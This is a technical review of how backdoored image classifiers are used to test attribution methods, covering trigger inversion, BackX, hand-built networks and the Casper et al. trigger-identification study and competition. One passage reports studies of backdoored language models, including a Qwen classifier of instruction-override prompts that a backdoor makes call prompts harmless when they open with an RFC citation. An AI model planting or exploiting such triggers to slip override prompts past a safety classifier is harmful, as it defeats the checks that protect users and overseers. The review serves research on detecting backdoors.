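Ya and colleagues ran the search 1,000 times on each of four models with the square trigger, starting from random masks and patterns. They measured how far each result was from the planted trigger using the Chamfer distance, which sums the distances from each pixel in one pattern to the nearest pixel in the other. Many patterns were far from the planted trigger and had a much lower loss, so the planted square was not the only way to get the target label, or the most effective.

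The lower loss is not very surprising, because the search minimizes loss, whereas the experimenters simply chose a white square. The patterns were also bigger, with an average mask size of 20.6 on CIFAR-10, compared with 9 for the square. The search hardly penalized size, with λ set to 0.00008. The study also doesn't report running this search on models without a backdoor. Ordinary classifiers may well have patterns of this size that produce a given label, and Ya and colleagues admit that telling these apart from triggers is very difficult, perhaps impossible.

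How closely the patterns matched the planted trigger also depended on the dataset and the trigger. The study counts a pattern as effective if its loss is less than 1.5 times that of the planted trigger. I call an effective pattern nearby if its IoU with the planted trigger is above a threshold, which was 0.3 for CIFAR-10 and 0.18 for traffic signs.

With Neural Cleanse, 42% of the effective patterns were nearby on CIFAR-10, and 87% were nearby on traffic signs. When the experimenters made the CIFAR-10 square translucent, the share on CIFAR-10 rose from 42% to 95%.

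They then stamped three of the synthesized patterns per dataset on test pictures and scored the explanation methods again. On CIFAR-10, LIME's IoU fell from 0.96–0.99 with the planted triggers to 0.07–0.31 with the synthesized ones, and on one synthesized pattern no method scored above 0.07.

Ya and colleagues conclude that the benchmark is unreliable because its results change with the trigger. But some methods may simply be better at finding white squares than irregular patterns. LIME's usual software for images groups adjacent pixels of similar colour, so a white square, unlike an irregular pattern, tends to form its own group, which LIME then only has to pick out.

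The outline of a synthesized pattern is also a poor standard for judging explanations. Because the search hardly penalized mask size, the mask may include pixels that the model doesn't need, like t2 in model A.

### Training against the most effective alternative

As a remedy, Ya and colleagues propose training a model to respond to the planted trigger and to as little else as possible. They call this method a generalization-limited backdoor watermark. Training alternates between searching for an alternative trigger and teaching the model to ignore it.

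The search minimizes

L(f((1 − m')·x + m'·t'), y_t) + μ·|m'|, subject to |m' ∩ m| ≤ τ·|m|

This is trigger inversion with a limit on how much the new mask m' may overlap the planted mask m. With τ at 0.05 and a square of nine pixels, the limit is 0.45 of a pixel, so the two can hardly overlap. If a candidate is more than twice the size of the square, or its loss is more than 1.8 times as high, the software rejects it and searches again, adjusting μ if the candidate was too large.

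The training step then changes the model's weights to minimize

L(f(x), y) + λ₃·L(f((1 − m)·x + m·t), y_t) + λ₄·L(f((1 − m')·x + m'·t'), y)

where y is the correct label. The three terms reward the model for classifying clean pictures correctly, for giving the target label when the planted trigger is present, and for giving the correct label when the alternative trigger is present. The experimenters set both λ₃ and λ₄ to 1. (One printed equation in the paper has y_t instead of y in the last term, which would strengthen the alternative trigger, but the pseudocode has y.) This is a min-max problem, because the search looks for the worst alternative trigger and the training reduces its effect.

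The results for CIFAR-10 include a check with TABOR, another trigger inversion method.

| Measure | Ordinary backdoor | After the remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on clean pictures | 91.7% | 78.3% |
| Attack success rate | 97.4% | 93.7% |
| Mean distance from planted trigger, Neural Cleanse | 3,979 | 23 |
| Mean distance from planted trigger, TABOR | 4,031 | 28 |
| Nearby share of effective patterns, Neural Cleanse | 42% | 100% |
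| Nearby share of effective patterns, TABOR | 19% | 83% |
| Effective patterns in 1,000 searches, Neural Cleanse | 1,000 | 63 |
| Effective patterns in 1,000 searches, TABOR | 1,000 | 12 |
| Average mask size, Neural Cleanse | 20.6 | 6.2 |

The mean distance fell by a factor of about 173 when measured with Neural Cleanse and 144 when measured with TABOR. The paper reports "more than 170 times" for both, but that is true only for Neural Cleanse. On traffic signs, where most patterns were already nearby, the Neural Cleanse distance fell from 218 to 24, and clean accuracy fell from 97.6% to 93.9%.

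Some of the improvement may come from the search rather than the training. Ya and colleagues chose different search settings for each model to get the best results. For the retrained CIFAR-10 model, they set λ to 0.093, more than 1,000 times its value for the ordinary model. A heavier penalty produces smaller patterns, which have fewer pixels whose distances can add up.

The 100% figure also covers only 63 patterns, because the other 937 searches found nothing effective. Those failures are some evidence that alternative triggers became rarer, but measuring how much rarer would require searching both models with the same penalty.

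### Whether the new ranking is right

Ya and colleagues consider their evaluation more faithful because it ranks the methods similarly on both datasets. The average ranks on CIFAR-10 (1 is best) show how much each change mattered.

| Method | Old rules | New rules | New rules, synthesized triggers | New rules, retrained models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 5.25 | 4.75 | 4.67 | 4.50 |
| Guided backpropagation | 3.00 | 4.75 | 4.67 | 4.50 |
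| Grad-CAM | 6.25 | 7.00 | 6.00 | 7.00 |
| Guided Grad-CAM | 3.25 | 4.50 | 5.67 | 5.00 |
| Occlusion | 1.50 | 2.00 | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| Feature ablation | 2.50 | 3.00 | 2.00 | 3.00 |
| LIME | 6.25 | 1.00 | 2.00 | 1.00 |

Most of the change in the ranking came from the scoring rules. Retraining lowered accuracy by 13 percentage points but barely changed the ranking. Perhaps ordinary backdoored models were already good enough for ranking these seven methods. But the ranking could also be consistently wrong, because all the models had the same design and the same kinds of trigger. A method that picks out white squares for reasons unrelated to the model would do well on all of them.

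Under the new rules, the plain gradient and guided backpropagation have exactly the same IoU in every test, although they differed under the old rules. The two methods treat negative signals differently and should not match this closely, so the software may have computed the same map twice.

As a further check, ten people graded the maps for ten traffic-sign pictures, and their ranking matched the benchmark's exactly, including the ties. But people probably prefer maps that highlight the conspicuous trigger, so their agreement is evidence of plausibility rather than faithfulness. The same paper warns that human ratings can be biased.

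Even if the ranking is right for the retrained models, it may not hold for other models. Yang and colleagues argue that a benchmark must not change the model whose explanations it tests, because otherwise a strange explanation could come from either the method or the change. The remedy meets this condition if the conclusions are only about the retrained models. But the retrained models' lower accuracy suggests they differ from ordinary models in more than the backdoor. Ya and colleagues themselves compare the procedure to adversarial training, which teaches a model to resist deliberately misleading inputs and may make it rely on different features.

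The remedy also restricts where a trigger can lie, but not how the model processes it. The last term of its loss penalizes patterns outside the square, but no term concerns parts of the square. In the two-pixel example, models A to D all ignore everything except t1 and t2, so nothing in the loss would favor the "and" rule over the "or" rule, or a model that uses both pixels over one that uses a single pixel.

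The measure of success has the same gap. Any three of the square's nine pixels have an IoU of 0.33 with it, so on CIFAR-10 they would count as nearby if they activated the backdoor. For one retrained traffic-sign model, the paper shows a pattern with an IoU of only 0.35 that worked better than the planted square, with an attack success rate of 93.8% compared with 90.2%, and half the loss. The planted outline therefore still doesn't reliably show which pixels the model needs.

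### Alternative triggers in later studies

In *Removing the Trigger, Not the Backdoor*, Abad, Franch and colleagues (2026) used the model's internal activations to look for alternative triggers. They subtracted the average activations for clean pictures from the average for triggered ones, scaled the result to length one, and called it the backdoor direction. In one CIFAR-10 model, moving the activations of clean pictures along this direction raised the probability of the target label from about 7% to nearly 100%.

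They then searched for slight changes to each picture that produced the target label and moved the activations in this direction. These changes often worked even after a defence had neutralized the planted trigger. In a CIFAR-10 model with a white-square backdoor, a defence called BAN reduced the planted trigger's success rate to 11.7%, but newly optimized changes still succeeded on 80.9% of pictures.

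This is good evidence that suppressing a known trigger doesn't make a model safe, but weaker evidence that the changes use the backdoor. Abad and colleagues optimized a separate change for each picture, and attacks of this kind also fool models without a backdoor. They tested their clean models only with the planted triggers, so there is no baseline for how often the optimized changes would fool a clean model. They agree that a high success rate alone doesn't show that a change exploits the backdoor, and rely on the direction to show it. But their formal account at one point defines the "backdoor region" as all internal states that the last layer assigns to the target label, which would include those produced by genuine pictures of that class.

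Alternative triggers are easier to interpret in language models because an experimenter can change one word at a time. In *Multi-Trigger Poisoning Amplifies Backdoor Vulnerabilities in LLMs* (2025), models trained with the trigger "James Bond" also respond to "Jim Bond", but respond much less when the two words are swapped or one is missing.

In *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors*, Lelle (2026) used such variations to find which part of a trigger a model had learned. The model, a small version of Qwen 2.5, classified prompts as harmless or as attempts to override a system's instructions. The backdoor made it call any prompt harmless if the prompt began with "per RFC 8472 section 3.2", a citation in the style of an internet standard. Lelle tried 42 other openings. Citations of any RFC worked 96% of the time, while citations of other standards with the same structure worked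 only 17% of the time. The model had mostly learned to respond to "RFC", not to the citation format or the number.

With the same trigger, a small Llama 3.2 model learned instead to respond to almost any opening that began with a lowercase "per", including a random phrase. These openings had an average success rate of 90%, compared with 5% for other openings. A different trigger, "system override authorized by admin token A7X", led the Qwen model to depend on a combination of words rather than a single one.

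## Restoring the highlighted pixels to see whether the backdoor stops

A model may respond to only part of the planted trigger, so comparing attribution maps with the trigger's outline is not enough. In their benchmark, BackX, Yang and colleagues also check the model's response. They replace the pixels that a map ranks highest with the corresponding pixels from the clean picture and run the model again. If the map marked what the backdoor depends on, the target label should disappear and the correct label should return.

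The recovering rate in the 2020 test used the same idea, but a rectangle around the whole picture would have earned a perfect score. BackX restores the same number of pixels for every method, so marking too much doesn't raise a method's score.

### Four requirements for a benchmark

Yang and colleagues start from four requirements. A benchmark should leave the model unchanged, run it only on inputs like those it was trained on, provide a known cause to check the attributions against, and use measures that change when the attributions get better or worse.

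Deleting the highlighted pixels fails the second requirement, and retraining on the modified pictures, as Hooker and colleagues did, fails the first. Neither procedure provides a known cause. Average Drop violates the fourth requirement because a nearly uniform map can score well on that measure.

Planting a backdoor also changes a model, but the change is complete before the test begins, so every method explains the same model. A method that does well on backdoored models may not do well on ordinary ones, because a trigger is an unusually strong and compact clue. The features that distinguish a tench from other fish are probably neither as strong nor as compact.

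### From a map to a restored picture

Let x be the clean picture and x̃ the same picture with the trigger. The mask S is 1 for the top k% of pixels in the attribution map and 0 elsewhere. The restored picture is

x̂ = x̃·(1 − S) + x·S

For example, a 224×224 picture has 50,176 pixels, so k = 1 restores about 502 of them, enough to cover a 20×20 trigger, which has 400. If all 400 are among the top 502, x̂ is identical to x, and the model must give its original output. A random map would restore only about four trigger pixels on average. With k = 0.5, even a perfect map could restore only 63% of the trigger.

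BackX then uses three measures. The first is the attack success rate on the restored pictures, which should be low. The second, trigger recall, is the share of the trigger's pixels that the mask S includes. It tests the location claim. Because every method restores the same number of pixels, trigger recall ranks maps of a given picture in the same order as IoU would. The third, fractional logit change, is how far the logits move, expressed as a fraction. Logits are the raw scores that a classifier gives to the labels before it converts them into probabilities.

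The attack success rate and the logit change both test whether the output depends on the restored pixels, but the logit change can reveal effects too small to change the predicted class. Suppose the model gives the clean picture of a harvester a logit of 11 for "harvester" and 2 for "tench". With the trigger, the logits are 3 and 12. If restoring some pixels lowers the "tench" logit from 12 to 9 and the model still outputs "tench", the attack success rate doesn't change, even though the logit has moved 3 of the 10 points back toward its clean value.

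### Why the correct label has to return

A low attack success rate can also be misleading, because a model can stop giving the target label without returning to the correct one. This could happen if someone built a map from an adversarial perturbation (a small change to a picture, calculated to alter a model's output) by ranking pixels according to how strongly they disrupt the "tench" score. The map would show which pixels most easily disrupt the model's output, but these need not be the pixels that caused the misclassification.

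In the harvester example, suppose that restoring the highest-ranked pixels lowers the "tench" logit from 12 to 4, leaves "harvester" at 3 and raises "tractor" to 6. The model now outputs "tractor", so the attack has failed. The "tench" logit has moved 80% of the way back to its clean value, but the "harvester" logit hasn't moved. Restoring the whole trigger would have returned both logits to their clean values. Yang and colleagues therefore require both the target label's score to fall and the correct label's score to recover.

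This safeguard is sensible, but it can also penalize a correct map. If a map finds half the trigger, the restored picture still contains the other half. The model may then give an odd third label because the picture is unfamiliar, rather than because the map is bad.

The scores also depend on how much redundancy the model has. If a model outputs "tench" whenever at least 100 of the trigger's 400 pixels are present, restoring 300 of them leaves 100, and the backdoor still works. Setting k = 0.5 restores only 251 pixels, so no map could stop the backdoor. Comparing methods on this model would still be fair, since they all face the same limit. But a method that scores worse on this model than on another hasn't necessarily explained this model less faithfully.

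### Whether the trigger alone changes the prediction

Yang and colleagues argue that in their benchmark, unlike the 2020 test, the trigger alone accounts for the changed predictions. This is certain in one sense, because the clean and triggered pictures differ only where the trigger is. An attack success rate near 100% also means that the trigger is enough to change the prediction on almost any picture.

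Neither fact shows which part of the trigger the model uses. Models A to D in the two-pixel example all had a perfect attack success rate, although one ignored half the trigger and another needed both halves. Restoring pixels in small groups can reveal some of these differences, which is the main advantage of BackX over comparing outlines.

Like the recovering rate, BackX can't test pixels outside the trigger. If the model detects a translucent trigger by its contrast with neighbouring pixels, a correct map would include some of those neighbours among the limited number of pixels it can highlight, and would score worse than a map that marked only the trigger.

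Even for pixels inside the trigger, the result depends on the clean picture used for comparison. Suppose part of a grey square covers sky of exactly the same grey. Restoring those pixels has no effect, even if painting them black would disable the backdoor. Testing many photographs reduces this problem, since few will match the trigger in the same place. For any single photograph, though, restoration shows why the model's output differs from its output on the clean picture, but not everything that the output "tench" depends on.

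### Choosing which output to explain

Yang and colleagues also warn that how researchers process the maps and which output they choose to explain can distort a comparison of methods. One such processing choice, taking absolute values, affected the scores in the earlier tests.

The choice of output matters because a logit and a probability can behave very differently. If "harvester" and "tench" are the only labels with appreciable scores, logits of 3 and 12 give "tench" a probability of 99.99%. Lowering the "tench" logit to 9, a substantial change, only reduces the probability to 99.75%. The probability depends on the difference between the two logits, so a pixel that only lowers the "harvester" score contributes to the probability of "tench" but not to its logit. A map for the probability and a map for the logit can therefore give that pixel different scores and both be correct. Yang and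 colleagues therefore look for one setup that is fair to different kinds of methods, and use it for their main comparison.

### Networks with weights set by hand

BackX tests trained networks, so its users still have to infer what those networks learned. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2023) avoided this uncertainty in *AttributionLab* by designing the data and setting the network's weights by hand, so they know which pixels the network uses.

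Zhang and colleagues found that designing the data to make certain features matter did not ensure that a network would use them. They trained a network on pictures in which objects in the centre and at the edge were both meant to matter. It reached 100% training accuracy but used only the objects at the edge, so a network that was actually trained behaved like model A. They connect this to the Rashomon effect, the statistician Leo Breiman's term for how many models can be equally accurate while using different information.

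The main hand-built network identifies the most common colour among several patches on a background that is the same colour in every picture. It detects the pixels of each patch colour, counts them, and outputs the colour with the highest count.

To detect a colour, it first needs to recognize whole numbers. It does this with ReLU, a standard operation in neural networks that replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves others unchanged:

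I₍>i₎(x) = ReLU(ReLU(x − i) − ReLU(x − i − 1))  
I_N(x) = ReLU(I₍>N−1₎(x) − I₍>N₎(x))

For whole numbers, the first line gives 1 if x is greater than i and 0 otherwise. The second line gives 1 only if x equals N. With N = 5, an input of 5 is greater than 4 but not 5, so the result is 1 − 0 = 1. An input of 6 is greater than both, so the result is 1 − 1 = 0.

A pixel's colour consists of three such numbers, for red, green and blue. The network combines three number detectors:

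C(r, g, b) = ReLU(I_R(r) + I_G(g) + I_B(b) − 2)

The result is 1 if all three numbers match and 0 if only two do. A detector for the orange (255, 127, 0) therefore gives 1 for exactly that orange and 0 for (255, 128, 0), which looks the same to a person.

The counts become logits, and the network converts them into probabilities. Pixels of the winning colour raise its probability, while pixels of the other patch colours lower it. If the counts are used directly as logits, a colour with three pixels has a probability of 73% against a single rival with two. One more pixel of the rival colour reduces that to 50%. The correct attribution map therefore has both positive and negative areas.

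By design, adding or removing any relevant pixel affects the output, and all pixels that play the same role affect it equally. This justifies using the patch outlines as the correct answer. The pixels of a planted trigger are not guaranteed to affect the output in these ways.

### Disagreement on a known rule

Attribution methods gave different results even on this network. DeepSHAP, a version of SHAP adapted to deep networks, correctly highlighted the patches. But it gave positive scores to some of their pixels and negative scores to others, even when the pixels were close together and similar in colour.

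Whether this counts as a failure depends on the scoring. Zhang and colleagues use precision, the share of a map's total attribution that falls on relevant pixels, and recall, which measures how fully the map covers them. With aⱼ for the attribution of pixel j, scaled to lie between −1 and 1, and gⱼ for the correct value, these are

precision = Σ|aⱼ·gⱼ| / Σ|aⱼ|  
recall = Σ|aⱼ·gⱼ| / Σ|gⱼ|

Suppose a picture has four pixels, and a correct map would give the first two a value of 1 and the others 0. The map (1, −1, 0, 0) wrongly shows the second pixel as lowering the output, but it still gets perfect precision and recall because the formulas ignore signs. If we count only positive values, recall falls to 0.5, because the map finds one of the two pixels that should be positive. Zhang and colleagues therefore also score positive and negative attributions separately.

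Zhang and colleagues also built a version of the network that behaves unpredictably on unfamiliar inputs. Its extra channels activate wherever a pixel's colour is neither a patch colour nor the background colour, and they connect randomly to the part of the network that does the counting. Covering part of the picture with a grey patch, as in occlusion, can then change the output for reasons unrelated to what the patch covers. They conclude from such simulations that the usual perturbation tests of faithfulness are unreliable.

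The result supports BackX's decision to restore clean pixels rather than insert blanks. But the experimenters added the random connections themselves, so the result can't show how often trained networks react this way. Restoration is also easier in the artificial setting because replacing any number of patch pixels with the background colour produces only familiar colours, whereas restoring half of a backdoor trigger may leave a pattern that is new to the model.

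### The cost of using artificial networks

Zhang and colleagues present their test as a sanity check. An attribution method is usually meant to work on a whole class of models, so they call it faithful only if its score is above some threshold for *every* model in the class. A single failure therefore shows that the method isn't faithful, but passing on one network proves little about how it does on the others. They also caution that evaluating methods only on designed networks might be biased.

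The argument holds only if the hand-built network is the kind of network the method is meant for. Zhang and colleagues argue that it is, citing its conventional architecture and its size. One of their networks has 17 layers and 675,033 parameters, compared with 10 layers and about 1.2 million parameters for ResNet-8, a small trained classifier.

However, similar size doesn't make the computations similar. The orange detector's formula implies an odd result for integrated gradients. On the straight path from black to orange, the detector's output stays at zero for the first 381/382 of the way and then climbs to 1. The exact attributions are 255/382 (about 0.67) for red and 127/382 (about 0.33) for green. Blue gets zero because its value is 0 in both colours, even though changing it to 1 would switch the detector off.

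Software has to approximate the path with a limited number of steps. If it takes 50 equal steps and measures the gradient in the middle of each, it misses the climb and gives all three channels a score of zero. If it measures at the end of each step, it can get a total of 7.64 instead of 1. These errors arise because the detector responds to one exact colour. A trained network probably responds more gradually, so a method could fail here and still work reasonably well on the networks people use.

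The more recent benchmark in *BEAM* (Brandt, Strisciuglio and colleagues, 2027) also uses a designed model whose correct explanations are known.

Researchers who set a network's weights by hand know its entire mechanism, but scoring an attribution map doesn't test whether the map reveals that mechanism. Zhang and colleagues built the counting part in two ways, one with uniform weights and one with unequal weights that produce the same count. The correct map is the same for both networks, so a method can mark every relevant pixel with the right sign without showing which calculation produced the answer.

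## Asking people to identify triggers from explanations

An attribution map can highlight a trigger only in a picture that contains it, and people who inspect a suspicious model usually don't have such a picture. Casper, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools*, tested attribution methods on pictures that contained the trigger. They also tested methods that generate images from the model alone, and asked people to recognize the trigger in those images.

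### Twelve backdoors in one network

They planted 12 backdoors in a single ResNet-50 for ImageNet pictures, which lowered its accuracy on clean pictures by 2.9 percentage points.

| Type of trigger | Triggers | How the trigger appears | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patch | Smiley emoji, clownfish, green star, strawberry | A 64×64-pixel image pasted at a random position | 92–98% |
| Style | Jaguar, elephant skin, jellybeans, wood grain | The whole photograph takes on this texture | 82–100% |
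| Natural object | Fork, apple, sandwich, donut | The object is really in the photograph | 31–43% |

Half of the patch and style backdoors work only on pictures of one class. For example, a green star makes the model label wallets as orangutans. For the natural-object backdoors, the researchers relabelled training photographs that already contained the object and left the pixels unchanged. They relabelled photographs containing a fork as "cicada", for example. The model then labels photographs containing a fork "cicada" only 31% of the time, so something else in the photograph must matter too, and the researchers know only part of the condition that activates these backdoors.

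### Attribution maps and an edge detector

Casper and colleagues applied 16 attribution methods from the Captum software library to two networks with the same backdoors, the ResNet-50 and a VGG-19, using 100 photographs with patch triggers. They scored each attribution map by its correlation with the mask of the patch. A score of 1 is a perfect match, and 0 means the two are unrelated. They also scored an edge detector for comparison.

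Occlusion was the only method that consistently beat the edge detector. The plain gradient, feature ablation, feature permutation, LIME and one way of estimating Shapley values beat it on average, but only modestly. The other ten methods, including integrated gradients and three versions of SHAP, did not.

The edge detector never runs the network, so its score shows how well a method can do on this test by marking whatever stands out. Casper and colleagues had blurred the borders of the patches so that the network wouldn't learn to detect sharp edges, but a smiley also has many edges inside its border.

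As with IoU, a low score doesn't prove that a map is wrong, because the network may use only part of the patch. Casper and colleagues also point out that methods that only slightly outperform the edge detector may still be useful.

A high score also doesn't prove that a method used the network. A program that marks patches of unusual colour might score higher than the edge detector, even though neither runs the network. A better control is to change the model while keeping the picture and the method the same.

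### The same picture with a different model

Let s(f, x') be the score of the map that a method draws for model f and triggered picture x'. The control looks at the difference

s(backdoored model, x') − s(comparison model, x')

This is exactly zero for an edge detector, however well it finds the patch. The comparison model can be a network with random weights or a clean network of the same design.

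Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, tested attribution methods on ordinary networks. They replaced a trained network's weights with random values, working back from the output towards the input, and drew new saliency maps at each stage. They also trained a network on shuffled labels until it had memorized more than 95% of them, though it did no better than guessing on new pictures. If a method gives similar maps for the original network and an altered one, its maps can't explain what the original learned.

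The plain gradient and Grad-CAM passed the randomization test, but guided backpropagation and guided Grad-CAM failed because their maps stayed the same however many layers the researchers randomized. Yet guided Grad-CAM had the highest mean IoU of the seven methods in Lin and colleagues' 2020 backdoor test. A method can evidently locate triggers well even when its maps barely depend on the network's weights.

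With integrated gradients, the outline of a bird was still visible after several blocks of layers had random weights, but the signs of the scores became unrelated to the original ones almost immediately. Adebayo and colleagues explain that the outline survives because the input dominates the product of input and gradient. With a black baseline, each pixel's score is its brightness times an average gradient. If the gradients are random, a pixel of brightness 0.9 typically gets a score nine times as large as one of brightness 0.1. A white trigger therefore tends to get large scores even from a random network, while a completely black trigger gets zero even from a network that depends on it. A benchmark that takes absolute values also discards the signs, the part of the map that responded to the weights.

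This test is easy to pass. A program that used the weights to seed a random number generator and drew noise would pass. Researchers still use the test, and sometimes conclude too much from it. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) finds that its maps change when the weights are randomized, and takes this as a sign that they show what the model really sees, but the change only shows that the maps depend on the weights in some way.

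A clean model is a closer comparison, because it differs from the backdoored one mainly in the behaviour the map should explain. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) made this comparison in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, using features that work much like triggers. In one experiment, they added a hospital tag to all X-rays of one class, so a network could learn to classify by the tag. They counted a network as using the tag if adding it to other pictures made the network predict that class more than 85% of the time, and as ignoring it if the rate was below 10%.

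They then drew maps for pictures with the tag and compared them with an ideal map that marks only the tag. The table gives the similarity (1 means identical) first for the network that uses the tag and then for the one that ignores it. SmoothGrad averages the gradient over noisy copies of a picture.

| Method | Bone age | Knee arthritis | Dog breeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.65 / 0.56 | 0.51 / 0.42 | 0.71 / 0.76 |
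| SmoothGrad | 0.66 / 0.53 | 0.49 / 0.48 | 0.76 / 0.73 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.67 / 0.46 | 0.47 / 0.41 | 0.79 / 0.77 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.81 / 0.61 | 0.76 / 0.63 | 0.88 / 0.81 |

Most of the similarity remains when the network ignores the tag. For dog breeds, the plain gradient scores higher on the network that ignores the tag than on the one that uses it. Integrated gradients scores 0.79 when the network relies on the tag and 0.77 when it doesn't, so the 0.79 alone doesn't show that the method discovered what the network relies on.

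The absolute numbers are hard to interpret because the ideal map is mostly blank, and matching blank areas also raises the similarity score. The differences are more informative. Guided backpropagation separates the two networks about as well as any other method here, even though it failed the 2018 test. So a comparison with random weights can't replace a comparison with a clean model.

Some apparent false alarms may also be correct. A network that "ignores" the tag under the 10% rule may still change its scores slightly when the tag appears. The problem would be greater for a patch that covers part of a harvester, since even a clean network's "harvester" score depends on what the patch hides. It helps to explain the target label in both networks rather than each network's prediction.

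Casper and colleagues report no maps from a clean ResNet-50. Their edge detector shows that the test is easy to pass without the network, but it doesn't show how much each method's score depends on the backdoor.

The 2022 study also asked 200 people whether they would recommend a dog-breed classifier for use. Some saw explanations and some saw only predictions. Without a warning about possible false clues, people did not clearly reject the networks that relied on one, whichever type of explanation they saw. Of those who were warned, only users of TCAV, which measures a network's sensitivity to a named concept, rejected such a network. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) uses a different measure to compare networks that rely on a false clue with networks that don't, and reaches a more optimistic conclusion about whether some explanations can reveal an unknown false clue.

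### Synthesizing images that resemble the trigger

In the second part of their study, Casper and colleagues tested nine methods that don't need a picture with the trigger:

- **TABOR** is a form of trigger inversion.
- **Feature visualization** adjusts an image until a chosen neuron responds strongly. The researchers used either the output neuron for the target label or ten neurons from the layer before it. They also used two ways of building the image, from waves (Fourier) or with a small pattern-producing network (CPPN).
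- **Adversarial patches** are patches whose pixels a search has adjusted to produce the target label on many photographs.
- **Robust feature-level adversaries** are also patches, but the search adjusts a network that generates realistic pictures. One version changes the generator's internal activations and the other retrains the generator.
- **SNAFUE** looks through 265,457 real images for ones that the model represents similarly to such synthetic patches, and keeps those that best produce the target label.

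Each method made 100 images per backdoor where possible, and the researchers kept the ten that scored best on the method's own objective. A separate group of 100 people judged each method by choosing which of eight options its ten images resembled, so guessing would be right 12.5% of the time. The wrong options had similar colours or meanings to the trigger. Another group saw the images from all nine methods together.

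The averages by type below come from the published results for each backdoor.

| Method | Patches | Styles | Natural objects | All 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TABOR | 20% | 27% | 9% | 18% |
| Fourier, inner neurons | 11% | 18% | 7% | 12% |
| Fourier, target neuron | 12% | 13% | 11% | 12% |
| CPPN, inner neurons | 29% | 10% | 33% | 24% |
| CPPN, target neuron | 62% | 6% | 45% | 37% |
| Adversarial patches | 48% | 18% | 25% | 30% |
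| Feature-level, changed activations | 51% | 12% | 80% | 47% |
| Feature-level, retrained generator | 42% | 13% | 71% | 42% |
| SNAFUE | 29% | 10% | 77% | 39% |
| All nine together | 58% | 8% | 81% | 49% |

The combination did best, at 49%, but its lead over the best single method was not statistically significant. Casper and colleagues also replaced the people with CLIP, a model that matches images with text. CLIP's average confidence in the correct answer was 21% or lower for every method.

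People identified the triggers for the weakest backdoors most often. The natural-object triggers activate their backdoors less than half the time, yet people who saw all the images identified them 81% of the time. The style triggers activate theirs at least 82% of the time, but people did worse than guessing at identifying them. So the scores probably depend less on how strongly the network responds to a trigger than on whether an image generator can produce it and a person can name it.

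Even a score well above 12.5% can be an accident. With TABOR's images, 45% of people correctly chose jellybeans, although Casper and colleagues describe the images as essentially random noise. They suspect the noise happened to look more like jellybeans than like the other options. The clean-model control would help here too, because if people also chose jellybeans after seeing images TABOR had made from a clean network, the 45% would not be evidence about the backdoor.

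Wrong answers are ambiguous too. For the fork trigger, 98% of people chose correctly with one version of the feature-level method and 1% with the other, although both explained the same network. Since 1% is far below chance, the second version's images must have looked like something else. But the search had optimized those images to produce "cicada", so they may have been good alternative triggers, which the survey would still count as failures.

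SNAFUE gave a similar result. When the researchers added the four planted patches to its collection of real images, its ten best images included the planted patch in only two of the four cases. In the other two, other images may have worked better, or the planted patch may not have resembled the synthetic ones closely enough. SNAFUE also discards any image that the network already associates with the target label, and a backdoor might make the network associate the planted patch with that label.

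Methods that used inner neurons did no better than those that used the target neuron, and clearly worse with CPPN. Casper and colleagues suggest that a network recognizes a trigger through many neurons at once, and that individual neurons also respond to irrelevant features. The way they chose neurons may also have contributed to this result. They doubled each neuron's activation on ordinary pictures and kept the ten neurons for which this most increased the target label's score. Doubling an activation near zero changes almost nothing, so this procedure would miss a neuron that responds only to the trigger.

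### The 2024 competition

The researchers then invited others to beat the 49% in a competition from September 2023 to March 2024. Casper, Yun and colleagues (2024) report in *The SaTML 2024 CNN Interpretability Competition* that Yun's team set a new record with a modified version of the feature-level method that retrains the generator. Together, the 2023 and 2024 methods let people identify all the patches and natural objects, but the styles remained hard to identify.

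The same ResNet-50 also contained four secret backdoors with natural objects as triggers. Competitors knew the target labels and could make one guess for each trigger.

| Entry | Spoon → lawn mower | Carrot → drum | Chair → coho salmon | Potted plant → punching bag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yun's team, retrained generator | Wooden spoon | Carrot | Chair | Flowerpot |
| Nicolson, TextCAVs | Spoon | Carrot | Chair | Potted plant |
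| Moore's team, FEUD | Spoon | Basket | Chair | Potted plant |
| Tagade and Rumbelow, Prototype Generation | Spoon | Carrot | Chair | Christmas tree |
| Nguyen, SNAFUE | Spoon | Barrel | White dog | Boxing gloves |

These results are stronger evidence than the survey, because the people guessing had no list of options. Hardly anyone would guess "chair" for a network that mistakes things for salmon unless the method had found something. The backdoors were also weak, with attack success rates between 18% and 40%. But the guesses came from the methods' developers or other researchers, who could use their own judgement to interpret the output.

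Both entries with four correct guesses compared the backdoored network with a clean one. TextCAVs starts with a long list of words and converts each word c into a direction v_c in the network's internal activations. It then calculates how fast the target label's score rises in that direction:

S(c) = v_c · ∇ₐ(score for the target label)

Here ∇ₐ is the gradient with respect to the activations. A word such as "grass" might have a high S for "lawn mower" in any network. TextCAVs therefore also calculates S for a clean network and ranks the words by the difference, which should put mostly words related to the backdoor at the top.

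SNAFUE's guess of "boxing gloves" for the punching bag was wrong about the planted trigger, but it could be right about the network. An ordinary network may well associate gloves with punching bags, because they often appear together in photographs. The organizers know what they added to the training data, but not everything else that makes the network output "punching bag". Casper and colleagues therefore go too far when they write in the competition report that known triggers let the organizers determine whether an interpretation is "causally correct or not".

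### What a correct choice proves

When someone picks the fork from eight options, their choice shows that the images looked more like a fork than like the alternatives. Together with the measured attack success rate, this is good evidence that the method can find a feature that matters to the network. The experimenters could measure that rate because they had added forks to the training data and tested the network on them, but someone investigating an unknown fault has only the images.

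When a synthesized image of a fork makes the network answer "cicada", the network might be responding to the fork or to a texture in the image that people overlook. Casper and colleagues warn that, without further tests, it is unclear whether synthesized images work "via their human-interpretable features or hidden motifs". One such test is to show the network photographs of real forks. SNAFUE partly does this by using real images as patches, but a set of real images can still leave several explanations open. In one result, the successful patches variously contained brown animals, eyes, noses, blue backgrounds and green grass, and the researchers couldn't tell by looking which of these mattered.

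Even if real forks do produce "cicada", this shows only that the label depends on the fork. The survey didn't ask how the network gets from the fork to the label, or what else it needs in the 69% of cases where a fork isn't enough.

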